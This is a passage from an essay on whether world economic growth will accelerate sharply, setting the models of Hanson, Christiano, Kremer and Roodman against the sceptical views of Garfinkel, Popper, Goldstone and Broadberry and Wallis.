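The May 2000 version gives an example in which the next era has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and arrives as gradually as industry did. If the change first became noticeable in 2041, the growth rate that year would be only 6% higher than the year before (for instance, 5.3% instead of 5%). Within six years, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous 2 million years.

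The 2004 essay gives a similar example with yearly growth rates. World product grows by 6% a year in 2039 and 2040, and the increase in 2041 is no larger than an ordinary fluctuation. Growth then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. If Hanson is right, steady growth today is weak evidence about whether a transition is a few years away, so the forecast is hard to test before it comes true.

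The historical pattern does not show what would cause such a change. Hanson argues that the cause would have to affect nearly the whole economy, since even a huge improvement in a small sector adds little to total output. Energy and land account for only a small share of spending, but about 70% of world income pays for human labour. He therefore thinks the most likely cause is machines that can do almost everything people do. Factories could make these machines as fast as the economy needed them, so slow population growth would no longer hold back output. In 2004 he expected such machines to come from scanning human brains and simulating them on computers, because progress in writing intelligent software had been slow.

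When Finney forwarded the essay, he noticed a tension with Hanson's earlier paper on the supply of and demand for investment, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). That paper argued that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, so a single invention was unlikely to push the economy quickly into very fast growth. Finney wanted to know how Hanson reconciled the two. The 1998 paper concludes from historical trends that fast growth might arrive in about a century and a half, later than most of the dates estimated from the growth modes.

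More recently, in Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, Hanson says that humanity losing its ability to evolve culturally is a greater risk than AI taking over. He also discusses falling fertility. If a new era can't start until the economy reaches a certain size, a shrinking population could delay it for a long time.

### Tests on later data

Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and then forecasting the next century. The sum of four terms predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The blended model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. It estimated the industrial doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but predicted that industry would dominate by about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the models are better at estimating how fast an era grows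 than when it arrives.

The first result is impressive, but industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the model can project an era that has already started. The forecast for the coming century is about an era that hasn't started, so a closer comparison would be a forecast made in 1700, before industry was visible in the data. Someone who used the first model's figures for hunting and farming, and assumed that the farming era would last as many doublings as the hunting era had, would have expected it to end around 2780. In Hanson's fit, it ended in 1730. Their forecast of the new growth rate would have been closer. Applying the two earlier speed-ups to farming gives a new doubling time of three to six years, compared with the 15 years economists later observed. This supports Hanson's view that timing is the weaker part of the forecast.

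Growth since 2000 provides another test of the two models. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* finds that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. The sum of four terms implies growth of about 2.4-fold, and the blended model about 2.7-fold. Roodman's figures do not include De Long's adjustment for new goods. Spreading that adjustment evenly over two centuries would raise actual growth to about 2.3-fold, close to the sum of four terms but still well below the blended model. In the blended model, growth keeps speeding up as the world approaches a 6.3-year doubling time, but so far actual growth has not kept speeding up. The forecast of a doubling time of one to three weeks comes from the blended model.

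### The check against archaeology

In another blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson compares his model with evidence about early humans. He assumes that the change from hunting to farming was about as smooth as the one from farming to industry. If so, growth should have accelerated gradually from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago. Many researchers had instead proposed a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which does not fit his model.

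He cites a news report in the journal *Science* that favours the gradual view. The anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had argued in 2000 that the roots of modern behaviour go back some 300,000 years in Africa. Newer work suggested that hunters were making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. A 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained many objects typical of much later sites, which suggests that farming villages also had a long prehistory.

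This evidence counts against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, but Hanson is testing a prediction his paper doesn't make. In the May 2000 fit, the change to farming was sharp (a = 2.4) and the change to industry was very gradual (a = 0.094). With a = 2.4, growth does not reach twice the hunting rate until about 7900 BC. Replacing 2.4 with 0.094 and keeping the other numbers the same moves that date to around 80,000 BC, close to the date in the blog post. The archaeology therefore supports a smoother model than the one Hanson fitted. However, it is evidence about tools and settlements, which may have changed long before population did, and you would also expect gradual change if growth had accelerated continuously, without separate eras.

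### From repeated jumps to a singularity

Output grows exponentially within each of Hanson's eras, so it stays finite in any one of them. Roodman observes that an endless series of such eras would make output infinite in a finite time. If the era after the industrial one doubles output every two weeks and lasts eight doublings, it will end after 16 weeks. If each later era is 200 times faster than the one before and also lasts eight doublings, the first of them will take about 13 hours and the second about four minutes. All the later eras, however many there are, will fit into the 17th week.

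Hanson considers an infinite series of faster eras unreasonable and thinks that growth would run into physical limits within a few decades at most. An era in which the economy doubled every two years would last only 40 years even if it went through 20 doublings, more than any era so far. He forecasts one more jump, perhaps followed by a few others. The pattern itself does not indicate where the series should stop, so he has to rely on physical limits.

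## The case from accelerating growth with slow stretches

Hanson describes history as long eras of steady growth separated by jumps, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks growth has been speeding up throughout history, though much more in some periods than in others. If he is right, the slower growth since about 1970 is probably another pause in that acceleration. Growth could speed up again without a new era, because the process that sped it up in the past would still be at work.

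### Christiano's list of doublings

In 2017, Christiano listed how long each doubling of the world economy had taken since year 0. He took the figures from De Long's series without the adjustment for new kinds of goods, and rounded them.

| Doubling ends | Years it took | Compared with the doubling before |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | – |
| 1570 | 600 | shorter |
| 1765 | 200 | shorter |
| 1860 | 100 | shorter |
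| 1900 | 40 | shorter |
| 1940 | 40 | level |
| 1960 | 20 | shorter |
| 1975 | 15 | shorter |
| 1995 | 20 | longer |
| Unfinished in 2017 | over 20 | longer |

Across the nine steps from one doubling to the next, the doubling time fell six times, stayed level once and rose in the last two. The level step comes from rounding, since interpolating in De Long's table gives about 41 years for the doubling that ended around 1900 and about 37 for the next.

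Two longer doublings in a row need not mean the pattern has broken, because De Long's series contains an earlier pair that was followed by faster growth. Christiano's list leaves out that pair because the list starts at year 0. By interpolation, world product took about 680 years to double by 820 BCE, another 820 years to double again by year 1, and about 1,040 years for the doubling after that. The next doubling took about 540 years, and doubling times then kept falling until the 1970s.

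This is the best precedent for treating the present slowdown as a pause, but it depends on some of the least reliable numbers in the series. If the true population in year 1 was two-thirds of De Long's figure, the doubling after that date took less time than the one before it, not more.

A later slow stretch also ended in faster growth. World product fell between 1100 and 1300, then more than doubled by 1600. Daniel Kokotajlo, in an analysis for AI Impacts, calls this a brief acceleration but suspects it is a different kind of case, because output had first declined. That seems right, since the Mongol invasions and the Black Death held population down in those centuries, and an economy can grow quickly while it recovers from a disaster. No similar disaster explains the slower growth of recent decades.

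### A chance of acceleration in every doubling

In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Christiano proposes a looser rule instead of fitting a curve to his list. He suggests that acceleration happens more or less at random, on a timescale set by the current doubling time, so forecasters should give it a substantial probability in each doubling.

Christiano doesn't put a number on the probability that growth accelerates within one doubling time. Suppose it is one half. In the year 1000, when the doubling time was about 600 years, there was an even chance of waiting 600 years without an acceleration. With a doubling time of 20 years, there is an even chance of waiting 20 years and a one in eight chance of waiting 60. If the probability is one quarter, the chance of waiting 60 years rises to 42%. Christiano also accepts that decades of slow growth are a reason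 to expect more stagnation than the rule alone would suggest.

Christiano illustrates the rule with someone in 10,000 BCE who wants to know when people will reach the Moon or cure a particular disease. Measured from 10,000 BCE, these achievements all came at about the same time, so predicting the Industrial Revolution would be enough. With the economy doubling every 4,000 years, he thinks that guessing "a few doublings from now" would have worked pretty well. But the answer depends heavily on what "a few" means. Two doublings lead to about 2000 BCE, three to 2000 CE and four to 6000 CE. The rule still gives the right order of magnitude, which is more than you would learn by assuming that growth would never change.

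Christiano expects that within 20 to 80 years the economy will be doubling every few years. In his example, a 20-year doubling ends in 2025 and is followed by doublings of 10, 5, 2, 1 and half a year, the last of them ending in mid-2043. The economy would grow 32-fold in about 18 years. During the two-year doubling, it would grow by 41% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth "explosive" when world product rises by more than 30% a year.

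Christiano had little idea whether this sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. The schedule therefore shows how quickly growth could rise once it starts to accelerate, not when that will happen. A slow decade after 2025 would rule out the 2025 start but not the later two.

The last entry in the list needs a correction. A reader pointed out that world product had doubled in less than 20 years, going from $33 trillion in 1995 to $78 trillion in 2014. Christiano agreed, and said he had used a series that shows slower growth than the usual statistics. The reader was probably comparing dollars of different years, since Roodman puts world product at only about $74 trillion in 2019, in the 1990 dollars that De Long used. Even so, Roodman found that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. The current doubling time is therefore about 20 years, roughly the same as the one before it in the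 list.

### From more people to more ideas

A list of doublings doesn't explain why growth would speed up. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a simple model of this loop with two assumptions.

The first comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so with a given technology each extra person adds less output than the last. Population grows until income per head falls to the level at which people just replace themselves. If technology then improves, population rises until income per head returns to that level. If land receives one third of income, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, population grows three times as fast as technology.

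The second assumption is about ideas. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and everyone can use an invention at no extra cost. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many useful ideas, and technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Putting the two together gives

population growth rate = constant × population

This is hyperbolic growth, and the model still produces acceleration if ideas get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population rises with population to the power of about two-thirds. The rate rises more slowly than in the simple version, but growth is still hyperbolic.

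Kremer tested the model on 37 population estimates going back to 1 million BCE. In a line fitted to these estimates, the population growth rate rises by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people. The line gives annual growth of 0.22% for 1500, close to the actual 0.25% over the next century, and 0.95% for 1920, close to the actual 0.92%. For the 1980s it gives 2.3%, well above the actual 1.8%.

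A good fit to one series can't establish that population caused the acceleration, since anything else that rose the same way would fit too. Kremer therefore also compared regions that lost contact with one another when the ice age ended and seas rose. If the model is right, regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have developed faster.

He found this for 1500, when the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. If technology had nothing to do with population, the four inhabited regions would have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order. Population density broadly followed the same pattern, at 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia.

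This is the best evidence for the loop, because it doesn't come from the shape of the world total. But it covers only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. The simplest version of the model also predicts too low a density for the Americas. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it gave 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimate.

### What happens when families get smaller

In Kremer's full model, population growth eventually falls, so population does not become infinite. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, income per head starts to rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Kremer notes that population growth in recent decades was below trend because of higher incomes, whereas earlier dips were due to war, disease or tyranny. His theory therefore gives a reason to think the present slowdown differs from past ones.

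For growth to speed up again, something other than population would have to sustain the loop. Davidson treats labour, capital and technology as inputs that all grew when output grew, until families began to get smaller in the late nineteenth century. Roodman gives a numerical example of such an economy, which starts with one unit of every input. In each generation, every input grows by an amount equal to output. Doubling all the inputs except technology doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. The last column shows the same economy with technology frozen, and the last row extends Roodman's example by one step.

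| Generation | Each input, including technology | Output | Output if technology never improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Growth is exponential if technology stays the same, but if technology improves, output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. Roodman points out that this acceleration is absent from standard economic models because technology in them improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. When he lets technology depend on output like everything else, steady growth almost never occurs.

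Roodman therefore thinks acceleration is easier to explain in theory than constant growth. But income per head in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and he admits that no equally simple theory explains why.

Jason Crawford, in Roots of Progress, describes several overlapping feedback loops, which run through research funding, transport, communications, market size and institutions such as patent offices. One of his examples is the threshing machine. The idea appears in an English royal document from 1636, but early machines bruised the grain or broke down, and by 1800 a single workman had reportedly built almost all of those in England. Threshing machines became common only in the middle of the nineteenth century, when machine shops could make precise parts and railways could deliver the finished machines. Crawford argues that engineers and investors today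 would close such a gap between an idea and its widespread use within years.

If Crawford is right, a fall in population growth need not end the acceleration. But his account is much harder to test than Kremer's, because he does not say how strong each loop is. He also accepts that history has many periods of stagnation and collapse, and that some drivers of progress have already reversed.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

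Roodman's statistical model is the most careful attempt to test whether one accelerating process, with some randomness, could have produced the whole record. Roodman sets it out informally as

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is world product, and s and B are the constants described earlier. The constant δ is usually slightly negative, to allow for things that wear out or that people forget. The shocks represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects last because an early stroke of luck makes the economy larger, and a larger economy grows faster.

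Leaving out δ and the shocks, each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes 1/2^B as long. All the remaining doublings therefore fit into a finite time, which gives a singularity date, only if B is above 0. A smaller positive B makes that date later. If the next doubling takes 20 years, all the remaining doublings together take about 63 years with B at 0.55. With B at 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and the total is about 300 years.

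This result depends on the form of the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If the growth rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each doubling, the first four doublings take roughly 70, 35, 23 and 17 years. These times shrink in the same pattern as the gaps of 1,000, 500 and 333 years described earlier, and their sum grows without limit. An earlier model of population and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee, which Kremer adapted, behaves similarly. The historical data may clearly show acceleration but still be too rough to distinguish between these forms.

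Ord also shows that infinite growth requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. That can't happen if the loop includes the birth and education of children. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) similarly argues that hyperbolic population growth has to fail when the singularity date is about a human lifetime away.

### How firm is 2047?

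Roodman fitted the model to world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and ran thousands of simulated histories, which vary widely. In a sample of 20 that start in 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinity by 3000 BCE and others have not reached it by the year 5000. Actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so a single process with random shocks can reproduce the broad shape of the record.

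Starting from output in 2019, the median singularity date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. This range describes how precisely the data fix the median, assuming that the model is correct. It does not allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. The date also changes with the data:

| Data used | B | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (Roodman's preference) | 0.55 | 2047 |
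| The same, with early output much lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early output much higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's figures from 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the date. In the second and third rows, Roodman divided or multiplied the earliest estimates by about 2.7, and the date moved by only three or four years.

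Recent data matter much more. The singularity was 31 years away based on figures up to 2000, and still 28 years away when the figures were extended nineteen years to 2019.

Growth has been slower than the fitted curve requires. On a simple hyperbolic curve, the number of years left before it reaches infinity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. If B is 0.55, reaching that point 28 years after 2019 requires 2019 growth of about 6.5% a year. Growth had averaged 3.7% a year since 2000. Using that rate with the same B moves the date to the late 2060s.

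AI Impacts found a similar instability when it extended the trend from different parts of De Long's series. The trend from year 0 to 500 put the singularity between 1700 and 2000, the trend from 500 to 1000 put it at about 2100, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 put it in the late twentieth century. The general pattern of acceleration is much more robust than any of these dates.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shrink as well as surge. When he adds natural resources that the economy uses up, his simulated economy takes off and then collapses. So even if the feedback loop is real, faster growth in the past could still be followed by a crash.

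### The nineteenth century was too fast

Roodman also checked whether the model could have predicted each period from the data before it. He fitted it to the figures up to 1700 and simulated growth from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time adding the previous figure to the data. Output was above the 90th percentile in all three tests, which would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the model were right. For the four most recent figures, from 1990 onwards, output was low compared with the simulations.

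Roodman's model includes random shocks, so it allows for occasional high or low values. But the shocks are independent, so a fast half-century should not make the next one more likely to beat the prediction. In the real data, fast periods cluster together more than the model allows, and so do slow ones. This counts against treating the Industrial Revolution as random variation around a smooth trend, and gives some support to people who see separate eras. Roodman has said that growth may accelerate in episodes, and that those episodes may all be behind us.

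Christiano suggests how a gradual process could look like a jump. Suppose one region has 1% of the world economy and grows by 5% a year, while the rest grows by 0.5%. At first the world grows by about 0.55% a year. A little over a century later, the region makes up half of the world economy, and world growth is 2.75%, about five times as high, although neither part has sped up. This could account for some of the bunching, but it doesn't explain why the region started growing so much faster than everywhere else.

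Christiano's main argument against separate eras is that a model with three of them fits the period since 1500 badly, even though its extra adjustable parameters should make it fit much better. Growth sped up repeatedly over those centuries instead of moving once from one steady rate to another. This is a fair objection to a simple version with sharp transitions, but Hanson's blended model avoids it by making the change to industry very gradual. Christiano concedes that the recent slowdown is unlikely under his own view, and that the standard figures for the years 1 to 1500 also count against it.

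### Does the choice between the two views matter?

Holden Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that a future surge in growth is plausible whether growth has accelerated throughout history or jumped between separate eras, so the choice between these accounts matters less than you might think. A surge would continue the trend under the first account and be another jump under the second. He is responding to the claim that growth has always been constant and that anyone who predicts a surge therefore needs exceptionally strong evidence.

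Karnofsky thinks separate eras would make the case somewhat weaker. If growth has accelerated continuously, the feedback loop that explains past acceleration is also a reason to expect faster growth, at least if something can replace population growth. If history instead consists of separate eras, another surge would require a new way of growing that nobody has yet observed, and the earlier jumps do not show that one exists. Karnofsky's best guess is that the data fit continuous acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously.

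He is right that neither view makes today's growth rate a permanent norm. But this supports only the conclusion that a surge is possible, not that one will happen in the 2040s. His argument also leaves out the possibility, which Garfinkel takes seriously, that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition with its own causes.

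## The case that each episode had its own causes

If farming and industry each began for their own reasons, the time between them doesn't help predict when the next burst of growth will come. The slow periods may well have become shorter, but we would have no reason to expect that trend to continue. Ben Garfinkel develops this case in his 2020 review of the evidence on premodern growth. Some economic historians also object that the supposedly stagnant periods contained plenty of growth that later reversed.

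### Three kinds of economy

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Garfinkel tests whether the growth rate of the world economy rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He reports "very little empirical support" for this. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single step up in the growth rate fits the evidence at least as well.

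He believes in separate episodes mainly because foragers, farmers and industrial societies seem to have grown by different means. Among foragers, human evolution and changes in climate may explain most of the variation in population. Farmers cleared land, spread and improved crops and livestock, acquired more draft animals and slowly found better methods through practice. Foragers who keep moving can't build up capital in the same way, so you would expect farming societies to grow faster. Industrial societies added fossil fuels, faster transport and communication, widespread education, modern financial and legal institutions, and organised research.

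Garfinkel also thinks Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas exaggerates the role of innovation in premodern growth. A farming population can double by clearing twice as much land, without any new ideas. The model may not predict hyperbolic growth at all if you estimate one of its key parameters from more recent data.

Garfinkel considers several alternatives to a hyperbola. Growth may have been steady within each era, as Hanson thinks, or it may have slowed within each era until a breakthrough let it surge. Garfinkel favours the view that growth in each era was irregular, with a rough ceiling on its speed. He compares premodern states with the worst-performing economies of roughly the last century, where bad political institutions held growth back and removing them sometimes produced a surge. On this view, a slow period has no natural length, because it ends whenever something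 happens to lift the ceiling.

### What the population estimates can rule out

In the discussion under his review, Garfinkel describes fitting this equation to population estimates up to 1700:

population growth rate = a × population^b

The exponent b plays the same role as Roodman's B, so 0 means exponential growth and anything higher means acceleration. The confidence interval was wide, running from about −0.2 to 0.5. In De Long's table, population rises about a hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1500. With b at 0.5, the growth rate would have risen tenfold over that time, and with b at −0.2 it would have fallen by 60%.

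Roodman replied that much of the review tests whether the exponent is 1, the value Kremer found for population, when the important question is whether it is above 0. He is right, because growth accelerates at any exponent above 0, and most of Garfinkel's interval lies in that range. But the interval also includes 0, so these estimates give no clear evidence that growth was accelerating before 1700. Roodman's own figure of 0.55 can't show whether it was, because his data include the Industrial Revolution.

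Roodman also objected to judging models by how well their curves seem to fit. If every mismatch can be attributed to random error, any curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline. A proper test checks whether the errors look random. If a model has population levelling off in 1950 and population keeps rising, the model's estimates will be too low in every later year. Kremer made such checks, and Roodman thinks Garfinkel dismissed Kremer's results too quickly. Roodman acknowledges that his own model does poorly on the nineteenth century by the same standard.

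Christiano preferred to compare average growth over very long periods. If the world grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years (5 to the power of 10,000/1,700). In De Long's table, population grew only about 43-fold over those 10,000 years, from 4 million to 170 million. With 13,000-fold growth, only about 13,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BCE. The estimates for that date are poor, but they are not wrong by that much, so growth must have been faster after year 0 than before it.

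This is the best reply to Garfinkel on the evidence, but it depends heavily on the end date and on the population in year 1:

| Growth after year 0 | Growth over the previous 10,000 years at the same rate |
|---|---|
| 5-fold by 1700 (Christiano's example) | 13,000-fold |
| 2.5-fold by 1500 (De Long's population figures) | 450-fold |
| 2-fold by 1500 (Christiano's allowance for error) | 100-fold |
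| 1.7-fold by 1500 (De Long's figures, with 1.5 times as many people in year 1) | 30-fold |

In the last row, population would actually have grown about 64-fold before year 1, so growth would have slowed down afterwards.

The disagreement is therefore partly about the years from 1500 to 1700. Garfinkel argues that an ecological accident distorts this period, because potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused much of the Old World's population surge. He also doubts that the population estimates are precise enough to show the curve's exact shape. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%. Christiano replies that anyone who believes in only two revolutions has to start the industrial one by 1500, much earlier than usual. An earlier start would save the two-revolution theory, but a revolution that takes more than three centuries to get under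 way is hard to distinguish from gradual acceleration.

Archaeology offers a partly independent check. Researchers count radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, on the assumption that more people leave more remains. In several regions, these counts show isolated bursts of population growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which the researchers usually link to the start of intensive farming.

Christiano finds this evidence less convincing. The bursts come at different times and seem to follow different events, and he says a model of gradual but random acceleration produces similar-looking curves. People who change how they live may also leave different kinds of remains, which would distort the counts. Garfinkel himself thinks there is about a one in three chance that the counts are useless for this purpose. He is also unsure whether researchers sometimes date "intensive" farming from the population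 growth that followed, which would make the link between the two circular.

### One cause or many?

Christiano accepts that the start of farming could have caused a fairly sudden change. If total food is the sum of what people forage and what they farm, growth will speed up once farming supplies a large share of it. He is much less convinced about industry. Garfinkel lists seven differences between premodern farming economies and modern ones, and Christiano argues that a long list weakens the case for a sudden change, because growth would have sped up gradually if the seven changed at unrelated times. When another commenter preferred the sudden-change view because its causes seemed more concrete, Christiano warned that with too many stories "it starts to get continuous again".

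Garfinkel answers that you can know several things changed within the same few centuries without knowing why. The changes may also have caused one another. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. In his account, England also had unusually cheap coal, and employment in trade and manufacturing supported literacy. Together these conditions made it profitable to develop fossil-fuel engines and, later, organised research. Garfinkel accepts that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so he attributes the earlier growth to trade and the new crops.

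Allen's account explains how the changes could have happened together, but it also resembles the feedback loops Christiano believes in, since each gain makes the next one easier. Kremer's loop needs only people and ideas to start, whereas Allen's also needs high wages and cheap coal in the same place.

Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than people had supposed, but he considers the two views about equally plausible. He also accepts that if history is as complicated as he thinks, we should be more uncertain about the future. His position is therefore close to that of Christiano, who summarises the historical evidence for an imminent acceleration as "maybe, maybe not". The case for separate causes removes a reason to expect the next burst on schedule, but it doesn't show that growth will stay steady.

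Roodman thinks that a little weight on his model is enough to matter, because the average future economic output it predicts is infinite. But an infinite average doesn't make an explosion likely. If you give the model a 5% chance of being right, it can add at most five percentage points to the probability of an explosion.

### Trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument against extending historical patterns into the future. He distinguished trends from scientific laws, which describe what happens whenever certain conditions hold. A trend describes what happened over one stretch of history, and it continues only as long as the conditions behind it do.

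Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes Popper's example of a thread that breaks. To explain the break, you need a law (threads of this kind break under more than one pound) and a condition (somebody hung two pounds on this one). You could not predict from a record of past loads when the thread would break unless you also knew its strength. Popper accepted that trends exist but thought it a mistake to treat them as unconditional.

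According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought astronomers could predict eclipses far in advance only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, which human society is not. History also happens only once, so you can't test a supposed law of development on a second human history, just as you can't learn that caterpillars become butterflies by watching one caterpillar that hasn't changed yet.

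This is a serious problem for forecasts from milestones. Korotayev's curve describes the history of life on Earth very closely, but the formula doesn't include the conditions the trend depends on, so it can't show when the trend will end. Grinin's repeating phases have a similar problem. Hanson does suggest reasons why an era might end, but he extrapolates from earlier jumps without knowing whether the conditions behind them still hold.

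Popper's argument is weaker against theories that name a cause. In one of his own examples, he thought Marx's trend towards the accumulation of means of production would be unlikely to continue if population fell rapidly. Kremer's loop similarly depends on higher output leading to more people, and that link has weakened as people have had smaller families. Popper's argument doesn't refute the loop, but anyone extending it has to check whether that link still holds.

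Roodman and Davidson consider economies in which something other than population growth could keep the loop going. A forecast that growth will speed up if this happens is conditional, the kind of prediction Popper considered typical of science. In Roodman (2026), the fitted model makes an explosion "all but inevitable" only if the same equation continues to apply. Whether it will depends on technology and population today, and can't be determined from the lengths of past slow periods.

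The argument applies equally to forecasts that growth will continue at its present rate. Steady growth of about 2% a year in income per head is also a trend, and it depends on conditions that could change.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because future discoveries will affect it and nobody can predict those scientifically without already having made them. This works well against predicting particular inventions, but less well against predicting how fast they arrive. A patent office can estimate how many patents it will grant next year without knowing what they will be for. The argument is stronger against Hanson's forecast, because his next era probably depends on one particular kind of invention.

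### Bursts that faded

The argument from shrinking stagnation also assumes that growth really was slow in the periods it counts as stagnant. The historical sociologist Goldstone challenges this assumption in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002). He uses "efflorescence" for a temporary burst of growth that does not lead to modern, self-sustaining growth. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China.

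Goldstone argues that Western economies after 1800 were distinctive for three new elements rather than for growth itself. These were engines that drew power from fossil fuels, the use of experimental science to solve practical problems, and a culture of craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood basic mechanics. In his view, this combination developed only in Britain and was unlikely to have developed anywhere else. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, adds that a theory of modern growth has to explain a sustained acceleration in income per head, driven by innovation in everything from energy to government, and not just an increase in iron and cotton production.

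The Dutch case shows how much the length of a slow period depends on which bursts of growth you count. *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2025) reports that Dutch productivity grew by 0.64% a year from 1540 to 1620, faster than British productivity in the eighteenth or nineteenth century. It then fell sharply until 1665 and barely grew from then until 1800. The slow period before the Industrial Revolution lasted about 140 years, from 1620 to 1760, if you count this burst, but goes back to the spread of farming if you count only bursts that lasted. Someone who includes efflorescences, the bursts that didn't last, would have to show that the gaps between them also shrank.

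Goldstone's claim that Britain was a fluke is harder to assess. Modern growth began only once, so we can't measure how likely it was. Even if each efflorescence had only a small chance of turning into sustained growth, a larger and better-connected world might have produced more of them. Luck and population could then both matter, and the wait for a breakthrough would depend on the number of attempts rather than the length of the previous wait.

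Recent growth within countries also has varied causes. *Growth Accelerations* identifies more than 80 cases since the 1950s in which a country's growth sped up rapidly and stayed high for at least eight years. These accelerations often coincided with more investment and trade, but most were very hard to predict. Those that followed external shocks tended to fade, while economic reform was a better sign that faster growth would last. This supports the sceptics' view that bursts of growth don't follow a schedule. However, many poorer countries could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere, so these cases are weaker evidence about when growth will speed up worldwide.

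### Fewer and milder contractions

Broadberry and Wallis have the most detailed evidence on what a slow period consists of. They separate the years when income per head rose from the years when it fell, which they call "growing" and "shrinking". Average growth is then

(share of growing years × average rise) − (share of shrinking years × average fall)

They apply this to 18 countries in Europe, North America and Australasia since 1820, and to Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain as far back as 1270. They also compare rich and poor countries since 1950. The table shows each kind of year's contribution to annual growth, in percentage points. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

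| Countries and period | Growing years | Shrinking years | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1700–1750 | 1.48 | −1.33 | 0.15 |
| Britain, 1750–1800 | 1.34 | −0.91 | 0.43 |
| 18 countries, 1820–1870 | 2.47 | −1.08 | 1.40 |
| 18 countries, 1950–2008 | 2.72 | −0.16 | 2.55 |
| Poorest countries, 1950–2011 | 2.48 | −1.63 | 0.85 |
| Richest countries, 1950–2011 | 3.19 | −0.37 | 2.83 |

In the 18 countries, smaller losses account for 79% of the improvement since 1820–1870, and larger gains for 21%. The share of years in which income fell dropped from about a third to an eighth. In Britain, income per head grew faster after 1750 even though average growth in good years fell from 2.85% to 2.47%. The average decline in bad years shrank by more, from 2.78% to 1.98%.

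Before the nineteenth century, income fell in about half of all years in the four countries with the longest records. Italy had more runs of three or more good years than Britain or the Netherlands between 1348 and 1870, but it also had more runs of bad ones. VoxEU's *Growing shrinking and long run economic performance* says that this pattern of large gains cancelled by frequent large losses dominated the last 10,000 years. The annual data cover less than a tenth of that time, so the claim is a plausible guess about the rest.

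These figures are less informative about causes than they may seem. Imagine an economy that alternates between growing by 5% and shrinking by 5%, and later between growing by 3% and shrinking by 1%. Growth in the good years has fallen, so the method attributes the whole improvement to milder contractions. But you could also say that average growth rose from 0% to 1% and that the swings around it became smaller. New technology might explain the higher average, while something else explains the smaller swings. Also, many good years in a volatile economy are just recoveries from bad ones, whereas a good year in a modern economy usually takes income to a new high.

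Broadberry and Wallis reject technology as the main explanation because British productivity growth rose only from 0.05% a year in 1760–1780 to 0.35% in 1831–1873. That rise of 0.30 percentage points is small compared with yearly swings of 2% or 3%, but it is slightly larger than the 0.28-point improvement in average growth during the eighteenth century.

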